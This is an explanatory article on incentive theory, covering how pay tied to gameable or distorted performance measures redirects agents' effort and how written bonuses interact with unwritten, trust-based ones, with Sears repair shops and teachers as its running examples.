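# Rewarding agents on measures they can game or on subjective assessment

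## The problem as it stood by 1990: pay, effort and imperfect measures

The principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, wants work done but cannot fully observe how another party, the agent, does it. The agent may be a worker, an organisation or, in more recent writing, an AI system. The principal sets a reward, to which the agent responds, and has to decide what that reward will depend on. It could depend on a performance measure, meaning a recorded quantity such as sales or test scores, or on somebody's opinion of the work. Agents can often game a measure. An opinion may cover more of the work, but it can be biased or inconsistent, and no court can enforce a promise based on it.

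Sears, the American retailer, paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, report that mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, that California officials prepared to close the repair business across the state, and that Sears abolished the plan in 1992. Sears could instead have paid each mechanic according to a manager's opinion of his work.

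Sears is the principal and its mechanics are the agents. Value is what a mechanic's work is worth to Sears, even if no one can measure it, so it includes future business gained or lost. Repair profit is the performance measure. It is verifiable because an outsider such as a court can inspect the books and order Sears to pay what it promised. Selling a needless repair is gaming because it raises the measured result without a matching rise in value. The manager's opinion would be a subjective assessment, a person's judgement that no outsider can verify. A good manager might notice an honest diagnosis that earned the shop nothing that day, but a mechanic whose manager withheld his bonus could not prove in court that he had earned it.

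Baker and colleagues blame the episode on the choice of measure, not on paying for performance itself. Short-run profits rose, but they think the harm to the firm's reputation was plausibly much larger. The theory economists had built by 1990 offers little help with a mechanic who sells needless repairs, because they were mostly concerned with luck.

### Hidden effort and the price of risk

The theory grew out of work on insurance and risk sharing in the late 1960s and the 1970s. Insurers had long known about moral hazard, the problem that people with cover take less care and the insurer cannot watch them. James Mirrlees was the first to study in general terms how a principal should motivate an agent whose effort she cannot see. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel Prize lecture (2016), describes the difficulty as a trade-off. The agent finds effort unpleasant, so pay has to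 vary with results. But results depend partly on luck, so such pay exposes a risk-averse agent to risk.

A small model makes the trade-off exact. Call the agent's effort e, and let its value to the principal also be e. The principal cannot see e. She sees a measure x = e + ε, where ε is noise, the variation that the agent does not control, such as a month in which few cars break down. Noise averages zero and has variance s. Pay consists of a fixed sum F plus a rate α on the measure:

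pay = F + αx

The rate α, or incentive strength, is how much the reward rises for each unit of the measure. The principal offers F and α, and the agent accepts or refuses the job. An agent who accepts chooses e at a private cost of e²/2. Chance then affects the outcome, and the principal pays.

A risk-averse agent values an uncertain income at less than its average. Under the usual assumptions (exponential utility and normally distributed noise) the discount is half the variance of the income multiplied by r, a number for how much the agent dislikes risk. Pay here has variance α²s, so the job is worth this much to the agent:

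F + αe − e²/2 − rsα²/2

One more unit of effort raises the agent's pay by α and has a marginal cost of e, so the agent chooses e = α and makes no effort when α is zero.

The agent's freedom to refuse decides who bears the costs. F has to be high enough to make up for the effort and the risk together, or the agent walks away, so the principal ends up paying for both. She therefore does best to choose the rate that makes the joint gain, value less all costs, as large as possible. With e = α,

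joint gain = α − α²/2 − rsα²/2

A slightly higher rate changes this by 1 − α − rsα per unit. The gain peaks where that expression is zero, which gives the best rate:

α = 1/(1 + rs)

| Rate α | Effort and value | Cost of effort | Cost of risk if rs = 1 | Joint gain if rs = 0 | Joint gain if rs = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

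When rs = 0, either the measure has no noise or the agent does not mind risk. The best rate is then 1, so the agent keeps all of every extra unit. The principal takes her share through F, which can be negative. An agent with no other prospects would pay up to 1/2 for the job, as a driver might rent a taxi and keep the fares. Harris and Raviv (1979) reached a related result in a more general setting, that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent.

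When rs = 1, the best rate falls to 1/2, effort halves, and the joint gain is 1/4. The principal could still get full effort by keeping the rate at 1, but she would then have to compensate the agent for so much risk that the joint gain would be zero.

Holmström gives the general version as 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where σ² is the noise variance and c″ is how steeply the marginal cost of effort rises. An agent who responds readily to pay has a small c″ and should get a higher rate. The formula has no term for how closely the measure follows value, because the model assumes that the two differ only by luck.

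If the principal may use any pay rule she likes, she can do better than a constant rate in this example. Mirrlees found that she can pay a flat wage unless the result is catastrophically bad, and punish the agent severely if it is. By making the cutoff ever more lenient and the punishment ever harsher, she gets as close as she wants to the outcome she would have if she could see effort directly. This works because, with normally distributed noise, an extremely bad result is overwhelming evidence of slacking, but nobody writes such contracts. In 1987 Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a reason to use a constant rate. They let the agent watch results come in and adjust, and showed that, under fairly special assumptions, a constant rate is then the best rule available. A salesperson who has already met a monthly target, or has no hope of meeting it, will push sales into the next month. A constant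 rate removes the reason to do so, since the next sale always earns the same. So before 1990 the theory did deal with one kind of gaming, moving real sales from one month to another.

### Which signals belong in the contract

Principals usually have more than one source of information for judging an agent. A shop owner may know a mechanic's profits, how other shops did that month, and what the foreman thinks. Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a second signal, y, is worth using alongside the result, x. He called y valuable if a contract using both could make the principal and the agent each strictly better off than a contract using x alone. His answer, the informativeness principle, is that y is valuable if and only if it carries information about the agent's action that x does not.

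The formal condition concerns the joint probability of x and y when the agent takes action a. If it splits into

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

then the action enters only through the part that involves x, and someone who knows x learns nothing more about the action from y. Paying on y would amount to adding a lottery to the wage. Insurance gives a neat example. Suppose that locking the door makes a burglary less likely but has no effect on how much a burglar takes. Whether a burglary happened then says something about the householder's care, and the size of the loss adds nothing. A risk-neutral insurer should charge a fixed deductible for any burglary and cover the rest, however large.

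Less obviously, the principle also applies to signals that are mostly noise. Holmström proved that a principal should use such a signal, however noisy, provided that it costs nothing to collect and use. Tying pay to it exposes the agent to more luck, but the principal can give it a very small weight. The cost of the added risk rises with the square of the weight, while the benefit to incentives rises in proportion to the weight, so the benefit exceeds the cost when the weight is small enough.

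In the linear model with rs = 1, suppose a second measure of the same effort is added, with independent noise of the same variance. Averaging the two measures halves the noise variance, which raises the best rate from 1/2 to 2/3 and the joint gain from 1/4 to 1/3. If the second measure's variance is nine times as large as the first's, it should get a tenth of the total weight, and the joint gain rises only slightly, from 1/4 to about 0.263.

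A signal can also help by revealing luck. Holmström's example is a repairman whose pay depends on how long a machine runs. Sometimes the machine fails because of a component he cannot control. If both sides can tell which component failed, the contract should pay him more for the same running time when the fault was outside his control. Comparing an agent with others in the same market also helps reveal luck, because if everyone's sales fell, the cause was probably not one person's idleness.

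Holmström's conclusion also applies to a foreman's opinion, since he found that even casual supervision can benefit both parties as long as what the supervisor sees depends at all on what the agent does. But he assumed that both sides observe the signal and that the principal pays what the contract prescribes. In a footnote he observed that contracts inside firms rarely mention such information, and suggested that firms honour the understanding anyway because they care about their reputation in the labour market. Later research examined whether a firm would keep such an unenforceable promise.

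Holmström acknowledged that the principle has limits. It does not show how much a signal is worth, which matters once somebody has to collect it. If the parties use only simple contracts, such as constant rates, an informative signal may fail to help. Even so, the practical message was fairly clear. Any free signal that adds information about effort belongs in the contract, and the main defect of a measure is its noise. A principal with a poor measure should average it over a longer period, strip out market conditions or add more indicators, and raise the rate as the noise falls. Holmström thought the principle helped to explain why real contracts are so elaborate.

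### Warnings from outside the theory

In the same years, people who studied organisations and governments had a different worry, that rewards could encourage the wrong behaviour. The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem in a 1975 essay whose title became a catchphrase. The updated version, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), starts from the claim that most organisms find out which activities are rewarded and then do them, "or at least pretend to do" them, often to the virtual exclusion of everything else. Sears, for example, hoped for honest repairs but rewarded profitable ones. The pretending matters most here, because it means an agent can get the reward without doing the rewarded activity.

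Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, later defended some of the organisations that Kerr had mocked. They argue that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do so. That is a fair objection to calling every such mismatch a folly, but it doesn't apply to Sears, which had no use for needless repairs under any goal. Holmström's complaint is that Kerr says little in his essay about what to do instead.

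*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), first presented in Hungary in 1974, is the usual source for what people now call Campbell's law. The psychologist Donald Campbell, who was concerned with public programmes, argued that the more heavily decision-makers rely on a quantitative social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The indicator becomes less accurate and, as a separate harm, the work it measures gets worse.

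Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, wrote in a 1975 article on British monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ..." The best-known wording, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. In Radix UK's *Big data*, an article about targets, Goodhart calls his law "a throwaway line in a speech".

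None of the three offered a formula or could say how strong an incentive a given measure will bear. Goodhart's law nevertheless contradicts the model's assumption that the link between effort and the measure, x = e + ε, is the same at every rate of pay. Under that assumption, a principal could use old records to estimate how closely x follows e, and rely on the estimate when she sets α. If Goodhart is right, those records may be a poor guide once pay depends on x, because they describe how agents behaved when little depended on it.

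The model cannot represent this because its agent has only one thing to choose. Value is e and the measure is e plus luck, so the agent can raise the measure on average only by creating value. If Sears had followed the theory, it would have compared each shop with others in the same region and averaged profits over many months, which would have removed most of the noise. The formula would then have given a rate close to 1. A mechanic who talked a customer into a needless repair would have kept nearly all of the profit from it, and a constant rate would not have discouraged him, since he was inventing work rather than shifting it between months. In the model, incentives should be strongest for the most precise measures, but a very precise measure can still be easy to game.

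Models in which the agent has several tasks, some of which raise the measure but add little value, appeared only from 1991. Holmström had met the problem before he became an economist, as a corporate planner at Ahlstrom, a Finnish conglomerate. At 23, he had to collect data from the factories for a model that would advise top management on how to divide investment funds. The people supplying the data wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans funded. He came to distrust the data and advised the company to give up the project. Yet the agent in his 1979 paper chooses only how hard to work and cannot game the measure, as the factories were trying to do.

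## 1991 to 2002: how paying on a distorted measure redirects effort

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks instead of one. They wanted to explain why employers so often pay fixed wages, even when good performance measures exist and workers respond readily to pay. The older theory implied that these employers would do better to tie pay to performance. But when an agent has several tasks, paying him on a measure both makes him work harder and draws his attention towards whatever the measure covers.

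Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents thought a fixed wage would be better, because they expected teachers paid on scores to drill the basic skills that standardised exams cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and good speaking and writing. In the single-task model, only the supporters could be right, because the teacher has no other task to neglect.

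### When tasks compete for effort

Suppose a teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. She teaches some of both without a bonus, because up to a point she likes the work. But she gets tired, so the more she does of one, the harder an extra hour of the other becomes. A bonus on test scores then leads her to put more effort into teaching basic skills and less into teaching higher-order thinking, which economists call effort substitution.

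Suppose each unit of effort the bonus adds to basic skills takes half a unit away from thinking. A unit of effort is worth 1 to the school in basic skills and 2 in thinking. For each unit added to basic skills, the school gains 1 and loses 2 × 1/2 = 1, so the best bonus is zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

More generally, let v₁ and v₂ be the value of one more unit of effort on the measured and the unmeasured task, and let k be the unmeasured effort lost for each unit of measured effort gained. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a best rate of

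α = (v₁ − kv₂) / (1 + rsc)

Here r is the agent's dislike of risk and s is the variance of the noise, as before, and c is how steeply the marginal cost of measured effort rises once the agent has adjusted the other task. Noise appears only in the denominator, so if the numerator is zero, the bonus should be zero however precise the test is. If thinking were worth more than 2, the numerator would be negative and the school would want to pay less for higher scores. Such a scheme would fail if teachers could lower scores without any loss to themselves, so the school should keep the bonus at zero. k can also be negative, as when preparing a grammar lesson makes it easier to teach essay-writing. A bonus on grammar then brings more of both, and the rate should be higher than if grammar were the only task.

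Commercial building contracts often reward finishing on time, but home renovation contracts rarely do, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference with an extreme case of their model, in which a builder is content to work a certain number of hours for a fixed price and doesn't mind how he divides them between tasks. Under a fixed price, he follows the owner's wishes. If the owner offers a bonus for punctuality, however small, he earns more from an hour spent on the schedule than from an hour of careful work, so he spends every hour on the schedule. If a careless job is worth nothing to the owner, a fixed price is better than any bonus, even if the builder is indifferent to risk and the measure has no noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that commercial clients can safely reward punctuality because their projects are more standardised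 and they can specify and check quality. Another plausible explanation they mention is that homeowners keep changing the design, which would void the clause anyway.

Real builders presumably wouldn't abandon all care for a tiny bonus, and the result is weaker when tasks are imperfect substitutes, as they are for the teacher. The result depends more on the assumption that the agent does decent work without a bonus. If the builder did only what a bonus rewarded, a fixed price would buy no work, and even a badly distorted bonus might be an improvement.

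Employers also have remedies other than weak incentive pay. A school could have one teacher teach basic skills for a strong bonus and another teach thinking for a fixed wage. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that an employer who can group small tasks freely should divide them this way, even if the two workers are identical. They concede that this is often impossible, since a factory can't make one worker responsible for speed and another for care when both go into making the same part. An employer can also ban competing activities. The model implies that rules about private business in office hours should be stricter for a bureaucrat on a fixed wage than for a salesperson on commission, because the commission already keeps the salesperson's attention on selling.

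Ownership can also help keep people from neglecting work that sales figures don't measure. At the time, fast-food franchisees paid the chain at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of very similar restaurants that the chain owned typically had no explicit incentive on sales or profit. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that the franchisee's stake in the restaurant's future offsets the strong incentive to sell today. A salaried manager has no such stake, so a sales bonus would draw him away from upkeep. They also cite research by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein on makers of electronic components, which found that difficulty in measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor that a firm would employ its own salespeople instead of using independent representatives. The research predates the model, and Holmstrom and Milgrom offer a second explanation for the pattern,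 that firms employ salespeople partly to stop them from selling competing products.

Prendergast (1999) draws on this research to predict more broadly that employers will seldom use explicit contracts for complex jobs, because workers in those jobs have many ways to shift their effort.

### Distortion as an angle

A teacher who neglects essay-writing for grammar still teaches something useful, but an agent can also raise the measure by doing something worthless. The Sears mechanic did this by selling a needless repair. In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, did it by giving her geography classes answers to questions on the state's basic-skills tests to improve her own rating.

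The economist George Baker's model covers both neglect and gaming of this kind. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed that a contract based on something other than the principal's objective will generally fall short of the best outcome, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. In that version, the agent works hard in the wrong circumstances, when effort moves the measure more than it creates value. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) used a model with several tasks and described a measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

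Let the list a = (a₁, a₂, …) record how much the agent does of each possible action. A unit of action i adds fᵢ to value and gᵢ to the measure, so

value = f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + …

measure = g·a + ε

An honest diagnosis that earns the shop nothing has a positive fᵢ and a gᵢ of zero, while a needless repair has a positive gᵢ and an fᵢ of zero or less. The actions cost the agent half their squared length, |a|²/2 = (a₁² + a₂² + …)/2, and pay is again a fixed sum plus α times the measure. One more unit of action i raises his pay by αgᵢ at a marginal cost of aᵢ, so he chooses aᵢ = αgᵢ. He therefore does each action in proportion to its effect on the measure, regardless of its value to the principal.

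With those choices, value less the costs of effort and risk comes to

joint gain = α(f·g) − α²(|g|² + rs)/2

A slightly higher rate changes this by f·g − α(|g|² + rs) per unit, so the best rate is

α = f·g / (|g|² + rs)

With a single action and f = g = 1, this is the old formula, 1/(1 + rs).

At the best rate the joint gain is (f·g)²/2(|g|² + rs). A principal who could dictate the actions would choose a = f and obtain |f|²/2, which economists call the first best. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, splits the ratio of the two into separate factors for distortion and risk:

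share of first best = cos²θ × |g|²/(|g|² + rs)

Here θ is the angle between f and g when they are drawn as arrows, and cos θ = f·g/(|f||g|). The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, so that the measure has no distortion, and zero when they are at right angles, so that paying on the measure achieves nothing. The risk factor approaches 1 as the noise disappears, so the squared cosine is the most a principal can get from the measure.

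Without noise, the best rate can also be written as (|f|/|g|) cos θ. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, calls |f|/|g| scaling and cos θ alignment. Scaling can change just because the units do. If Sears recorded profits in cents instead of dollars, g would be 100 times as long and the best rate would be one hundredth as large, but no one would act differently.

### A mechanic with three actions

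Suppose the mechanic can make needed repairs, give honest diagnoses, and sell needless repairs. Needed repairs are valuable and measured, honest diagnoses are valuable but unmeasured, and needless repairs raise measured profit but have no value. In that order, f = (1, 1, 0) and g = (1, 0, 1). Then f·g = 1 and |g|² = 2, so the best rate without noise is 1/2.

| Rate α | Needed repairs | Diagnosis | Needless repairs | Measure | Value | Cost of effort | Joint gain |
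|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 3/16 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| First best | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The angle between f and g is 60 degrees, so its cosine is 1/2 and the best rate yields a quarter of the first-best surplus. Raising the rate from 1/2 to 1 increases value, but it increases the cost of effort more. Sears pays for all of that effort, including the effort of selling needless repairs, and at a rate of 1 no surplus remains. The measure is 1 under both the best rate and the first best, although value is four times as high in the first best.

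The example assumes that needless repairs do no harm. If each unit of needless repairs reduced Sears's future business by one unit, f would be (1, 1, −1), f·g would be zero, and the best rate would be zero, so Sears would have been right to abolish the plan.

In Baker's model, gaming lowers the best rate, but leaving a useful task out of the measure does not. If Sears could exclude needless repairs from the measure, g would be (1, 0, 0), the best rate would rise to 1, and the joint gain would be 1/2. Diagnosis would still get no effort, but weakening the incentive for needed repairs wouldn't help, because the actions don't compete for effort. If the measure instead included diagnosis and still counted needless repairs, g would be (1, 1, 1) and the best rate would be only 2/3, although the joint gain would be higher, at 2/3. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, leaving out a task can also weaken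 the best incentive, because a bonus for other tasks takes effort away from that task.

Adding noise to the original measure, with rs = 2, lowers the best rate to 1/4 and the joint gain to 1/8. The older theory's remedies for noise could bring the gain back to at most 1/4. An undistorted measure, with g = f and the same amount of noise, would yield 1/2. Sears should prefer an undistorted measure to a noiseless profit figure unless the undistorted measure's rs exceeds 6.

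The squared cosine is exact only when all actions are equally costly and none affects the cost of another. When actions do affect each other's costs, Budde shows that the relevant angle is the one between the efforts the pay scheme produces and the best efforts. For the teacher, f = (1, 2) and g = (1, 0), so the squared cosine is 1/5, but because of effort substitution a bonus captures none of the possible gain over a fixed wage. In Budde's own example, the squared cosine is too low. Only one of two tasks has value, but doing either makes the other easier. A measure that counts both equally has a squared cosine of 1/2 but yields 3/4 of the first best when the agent is risk-neutral.

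### Why a good record can mislead

A measure that has closely followed value in the past can still give poor incentives when a principal pays on it. Gibbons credits a paper that Baker published in 2000 with making this clear. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may move together because both rise in booms and fall in recessions. But a manager paid a bonus on earnings has reason to ignore long-run projects, which affect the share price but add nothing to this year's earnings.

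In the model, mechanics who face the same rate and have the same costs all choose the same actions, so any differences in their records come from noise. If the same shock affects both value and the measure, the two can be perfectly correlated even when f and g are at right angles and the best rate is zero.

The model also gives Goodhart's warning a precise mechanism. A bonus changes the mix of actions the agent chooses, although each action affects the measure as it did before. If Sears had compared its shops while mechanics earned a fixed wage, few mechanics would have invented repairs, and profits would have closely followed needed repairs. A bonus would then have led mechanics to invent repairs, an action largely missing from those records.

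Knowing how value changes with the rate would be more useful. In the model, a higher rate adds f·g units of value for every |g|² units it adds to the measure, and without noise the best rate is the ratio f·g/|g|². The three-action mechanic produces one extra unit of value for every two extra units of measured profit, so his best rate is 1/2. A principal could estimate this ratio by trying a bonus in a few shops, but only if she could assess value there.

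Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, recount how Baker applied the idea to schools. A school system may give standardised tests but not pay teachers on the scores, because a bonus would encourage them to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen object that withholding the bonus may not be enough, because good scores may convince the school that a teacher is talented and bring her a raise later. She therefore still has some reason to teach to the test.

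### Correcting one measure with another

A principal whose measures are all distorted may be able to combine them into an undistorted one. In 1994 the accounting researchers Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie worked out how to weight several measures when the agent has several tasks. They used the term "congruity" for the match between a measure and the principal's aims.

Suppose Sears also counts returning customers. Each unit of honest diagnosis raises the count by one and each unit of needless repairs lowers it by one, so the actions' effects on the count are (0, 1, −1). Adding these to their effects on profit, (1, 0, 1), gives (1, 1, 0), which is f. If neither measure has noise, paying a rate of 1 on each cancels the reward for needless repairs and achieves the first best.

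But customers return or stay away for many reasons, so the count is probably noisy. Suppose rs = 1 for the count and profit still has no noise. The best rates are then 0.8 on profit and 0.6 on returning customers. The mechanic sells 0.2 units of needless repairs, and the joint gain is 0.7. If rs for the count rises to 3, the best rates fall to 2/3 and 1/3, and the joint gain falls to 1/2. As the noise increases further, the rate on the count shrinks towards zero and the rate on profit falls back towards 1/2. Even though profit is measured without noise, a strong incentive on it is worthwhile only if paying on the count also discourages gaming.

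A measure unrelated to value can help when combined with another. If a count of needless repairs, with effects (0, 0, 1), is the only measure, the best rate for it is zero. When the contract also pays on profit, a rate of −1 on the count removes the reward for gaming and raises the joint gain from 1/4 to 1/2.

Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, applied Feltham and Xie's solution to the balanced scorecard, a management tool that tracks financial results alongside measures such as customer satisfaction. He calls a set of measures balanced if no action can change one of them without changing either another measure or value. If the agent is indifferent to risk and none of the measures duplicates the others, a fixed formula based on a balanced set achieves the first best. The formula requires every measure in the set, so all of them must be verifiable,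 but customer and employee surveys often aren't.

Extra measures also cost money. In *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies*, Thiele models a principal who can either invest in the means to generate them or delegate the job to a supervisor. In the model, delegation is better when the measure she already has for free is distorted enough.

### What the principal has to know

To calculate any of these rates, the principal needs to know how each action affects both value and the measure. If Sears had not thought of needless repairs, it would have taken g to be (1, 0, 0), set the rate at 1, and expected a joint gain of 1/2. But its mechanics would have thought of them, and the actual gain would have been zero.

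Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, argue that gaming is harder to predict, and therefore harder to deter, when the agent knows more about the environment than the principal does. In their model, only the agent knows which of two tasks takes him less effort. If the principal announces constant pay rates in advance, she can't get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even by offering a choice of contracts.

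The models also leave out subjective assessment. For simplicity, Gibbons's version of Baker's model assumes that nobody ever observes the agent's total contribution, although the principal eventually benefits from it. This is plainly unrealistic in a repair shop, where a manager may well see a mechanic replace brakes that still work. Baker and colleagues let the principal use such knowledge by adding an unwritten bonus to the one based on the measure.

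## 1994: combining a measured bonus with an unwritten one

No court can make a firm pay an unwritten bonus, so a mechanic who is promised one has to decide whether to believe the firm. In the final version of their 1993 paper, published in 1994, Baker and colleagues asked how large a bonus the firm can promise before he should stop believing it. They also asked how the answer changes when the firm can offer a court-enforceable bonus based on a distorted measure.

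A promise to pay on a verifiable measure is an explicit contract. Baker and colleagues call an unenforceable promise an implicit contract, and later writers mostly call it a relational contract. The firm keeps such a promise only if the future cooperation it would lose by breaking it is worth more than the bonus it would save. Holmström had suggested this in his 1979 footnote, and Clive Bull had built a model of such promises in 1987. Baker and colleagues' new step was to combine a written bonus and an unwritten one in the same pay package.

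### A measure that is right only on average

In each period the worker chooses a, the probability that his work succeeds. A success is worth 1 to the firm and a failure is worth nothing. The firm and the worker both see whether the work succeeded, but his contribution is too complex and subtle to prove in court. A court can check a second outcome, such as whether the mechanic met a profit target, and the worker achieves that outcome with probability μa.

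The worker learns μ before he decides how hard to work, but the firm never learns it. Baker and colleagues interpret different values of μ as different kinds of day. When μ is close to 1, effort raises value and the measure about equally. When it is close to zero, hard work creates value but hardly affects the measure. When it is far above 1, a little effort is enough to meet the target, although it creates little value. For a mechanic, that might be a day when several trusting customers bring in old cars. The average of μ is 1, so the measure is right on average, and the variance of μ is v.

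Pay has three parts: a fixed sum F, a written bonus β if the measured outcome is good, and an unwritten bonus b if the work succeeded. The worker's disutility from effort a is γa², where γ is a constant. He does not mind risk, so noise is harmless here. From here on, r stands for the firm's discount rate, the rate at which money loses value by arriving one period later.

The firm makes an offer, and the worker either accepts it or takes another job worth w to him. If he accepts, he sees μ and chooses a. Once the two outcomes are known, the firm pays β if it is due, because a court would enforce it. The firm then decides whether to pay b.

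Raising a by one unit brings the worker b + μβ on average and has a marginal cost of 2γa, so he chooses

a = (b + μβ) / 2γ

If the firm could dictate the agent's effort, it would set the marginal cost of effort equal to the value of a success, which is 1, and ask for a = 1/(2γ) every day.

Consider the written bonus alone. With β = 1, the worker makes the right effort on average but puts it into the wrong days. Because the cost of effort rises with its square, working twice as hard one day and not at all the next costs twice as much as working steadily. As before, the firm bears that cost through F. Averaged over all kinds of day, value less the cost of effort is

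[2β − β²(1 + v)] / 4γ

which is highest at

β = 1/(1 + v)

The more μ varies, the weaker the written bonus should be, which is why v measures distortion. At the best bonus rate, the firm and the worker together get a fraction 1/(1 + v) of the first-best surplus. This fraction corresponds to the squared cosine in Baker's geometry.

### What makes the promise believable

The unwritten bonus does not have this defect. If b = 1 and the worker believes the firm will pay it, he expects to receive the full value of each success, so he ignores μ and makes the first-best effort every day. But once he has succeeded, the firm already has the value of his work and can save b by claiming that he did badly. If the two deal with each other only once, the firm will do so. The worker foresees this and makes no effort, so the firm has no reason to hire him.

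Baker and colleagues therefore let the relationship continue indefinitely. The worker trusts the firm until it withholds a bonus it owes, and never trusts it again. The same holds if the firm hires a new worker every period, as long as each one knows how it treated the earlier ones.

Withholding the bonus saves b once. Paying it keeps the worker's trust, which adds some amount G to the firm's profit in every later period. A stream of G per period is worth G/r today, so the firm pays only if G/r is at least b:

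G ≥ rb

Without a usable measure, a firm that loses the worker's trust also loses the worker, so G is the whole profit from employing him, which is (2b − b²)/4γ − w.

The paper's figures use γ = 3 and w = 0.02. If a success is worth $1,000, the worker's alternative is worth $20 a period. Under the first best, he succeeds one time in six and the firm earns about $63 a period. At a discount rate of 5%, the firm can credibly promise the full $1,000 bonus because withholding it is worth $50 a period, less than the $63 the firm earns. At 7%, withholding it is worth $70 a period, and the largest believable bonus is $890. That falls to $690 at 8%, and at 9% no bonus is believable. The drop is abrupt because a smaller bonus also produces less effort, and the profit from that effort has to cover the worker's alternative before it can support any promise.

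The discount rate also reflects the chance that the relationship will end. A firm that discounts the future at 3% and sees a 4.6% chance of that each period behaves as if its rate were 8%. On these numbers, a small rise in the risk of closure could make the promise impossible to sustain.

### Both bonuses together

When the firm uses both bonuses, value less the cost of effort becomes

[2(b + β) − b² − 2bβ − β²(1 + v)] / 4γ

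For any given b, this is highest when

β = (1 − b)/(1 + v)

An unwritten bonus of b supplies a fraction b of the incentive the worker ought to have. The written bonus then treats the missing fraction, 1 − b, just as it would treat the whole problem on its own. A firm that can promise b = 1 has no use for the measure. Putting the best β into the formula for profit gives

profit = [1 − (1 − b)² × v/(1 + v)] / 4γ − w

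A firm with a usable measure has something to fall back on if it breaks its promise. The worker will never again believe in an unwritten bonus, but he has no reason to refuse a written one that a court will enforce. What the firm gains from his trust is therefore only the difference between its profit with both bonuses and its profit with the written bonus alone:

G = b(2 − b)/4γ × v/(1 + v)

The largest b for which this is at least rb is

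b = 2 − 4γr(1 + v)/v

If the formula gives a number above 1, the firm promises 1, and if the number is negative, the firm can't promise anything. The formula applies as long as the written bonus alone is profitable. The table uses γ = 3, w = 0.02 and r = 8%, and shows profits per period when a success is worth $1,000.

| Distortion v | β, measure only | Profit, measure only | b, both | β, both | Profit, both |
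|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $63 | 0 | 1 | $63 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | $36 | 0 | 0.67 | $36 |
| 12/13 | 0.52 | $23 | 0 | 0.52 | $23 |
| 2 | 0.33 | $8 | 0.56 | 0.15 | $53 |
| 19/6 | 0.24 | $0 | 0.74 | 0.06 | $59 |
| 10 | 0.09 | −$12 | 0.71 | 0.03 | $57 |

At v = 2 the firm earns $53 when the worker trusts it and $8 when he doesn't. The difference of $45 a period is worth $560 today, which equals the unwritten bonus it would save by cheating. The written bonus falls from 0.33 to about 0.15, because the unwritten one now provides most of the incentive.

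When v is 12/13 or less, the firm cannot use an unwritten bonus. The measure is still quite distorted, and the firm earns only $23 of a possible $63. But the measure works well enough that the firm would lose too little if it were caught breaking a promise, so the worker should not believe a promise of even a small bonus.

Oddly, a firm can therefore earn more with a more distorted measure. A firm whose measure has a distortion of 2 earns $53, more than twice as much as one whose measure has a distortion of 12/13. Improving the measure from the first level to the second would cost the firm $30 a period, because it would destroy the trust on which most of the profit depends. To earn $59 from the measure alone, the firm would have to get v below about 0.06.

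A patient firm can suffer in the same way. At a discount rate of 5%, an unwritten bonus would achieve the first best if no measure existed. Once the firm has a measure with v = 0.4, it can't credibly promise an unwritten bonus, and its profit falls from $63 to about $40. The firm would like to commit to never using the measure, but if it failed to pay a promised bonus, it would then want to use the measure, and the worker would agree.

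Sloof and Sonnemans (2011), in *The interaction between explicit and relational incentives*, tested this reasoning in a laboratory. Their subjects repeatedly played a trust game, in which one player gains from relying on another only if the other chooses to reciprocate. One of the game's two versions had worse payoffs and represented a bad explicit contract. Subjects played both versions and then chose between them. Cooperation was more likely in the version with worse payoffs, as the theory predicts, and subjects chose that version more often when the game had no fixed end. The experiment supports the logic of the fallback, but it doesn't show how often real firms have a measure good enough to undermine their own promises, because the experimenters set the payoffs.

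### When a better measure supports the promise

Below v = 19/6 the two kinds of bonus are substitutes. As the measure improves, the written bonus grows and the unwritten one shrinks. A better measure raises the firm's profit whether or not it keeps its word, but the increase is larger for a firm that has broken its word and has only the measure to rely on, so the firm gains less from being trusted.

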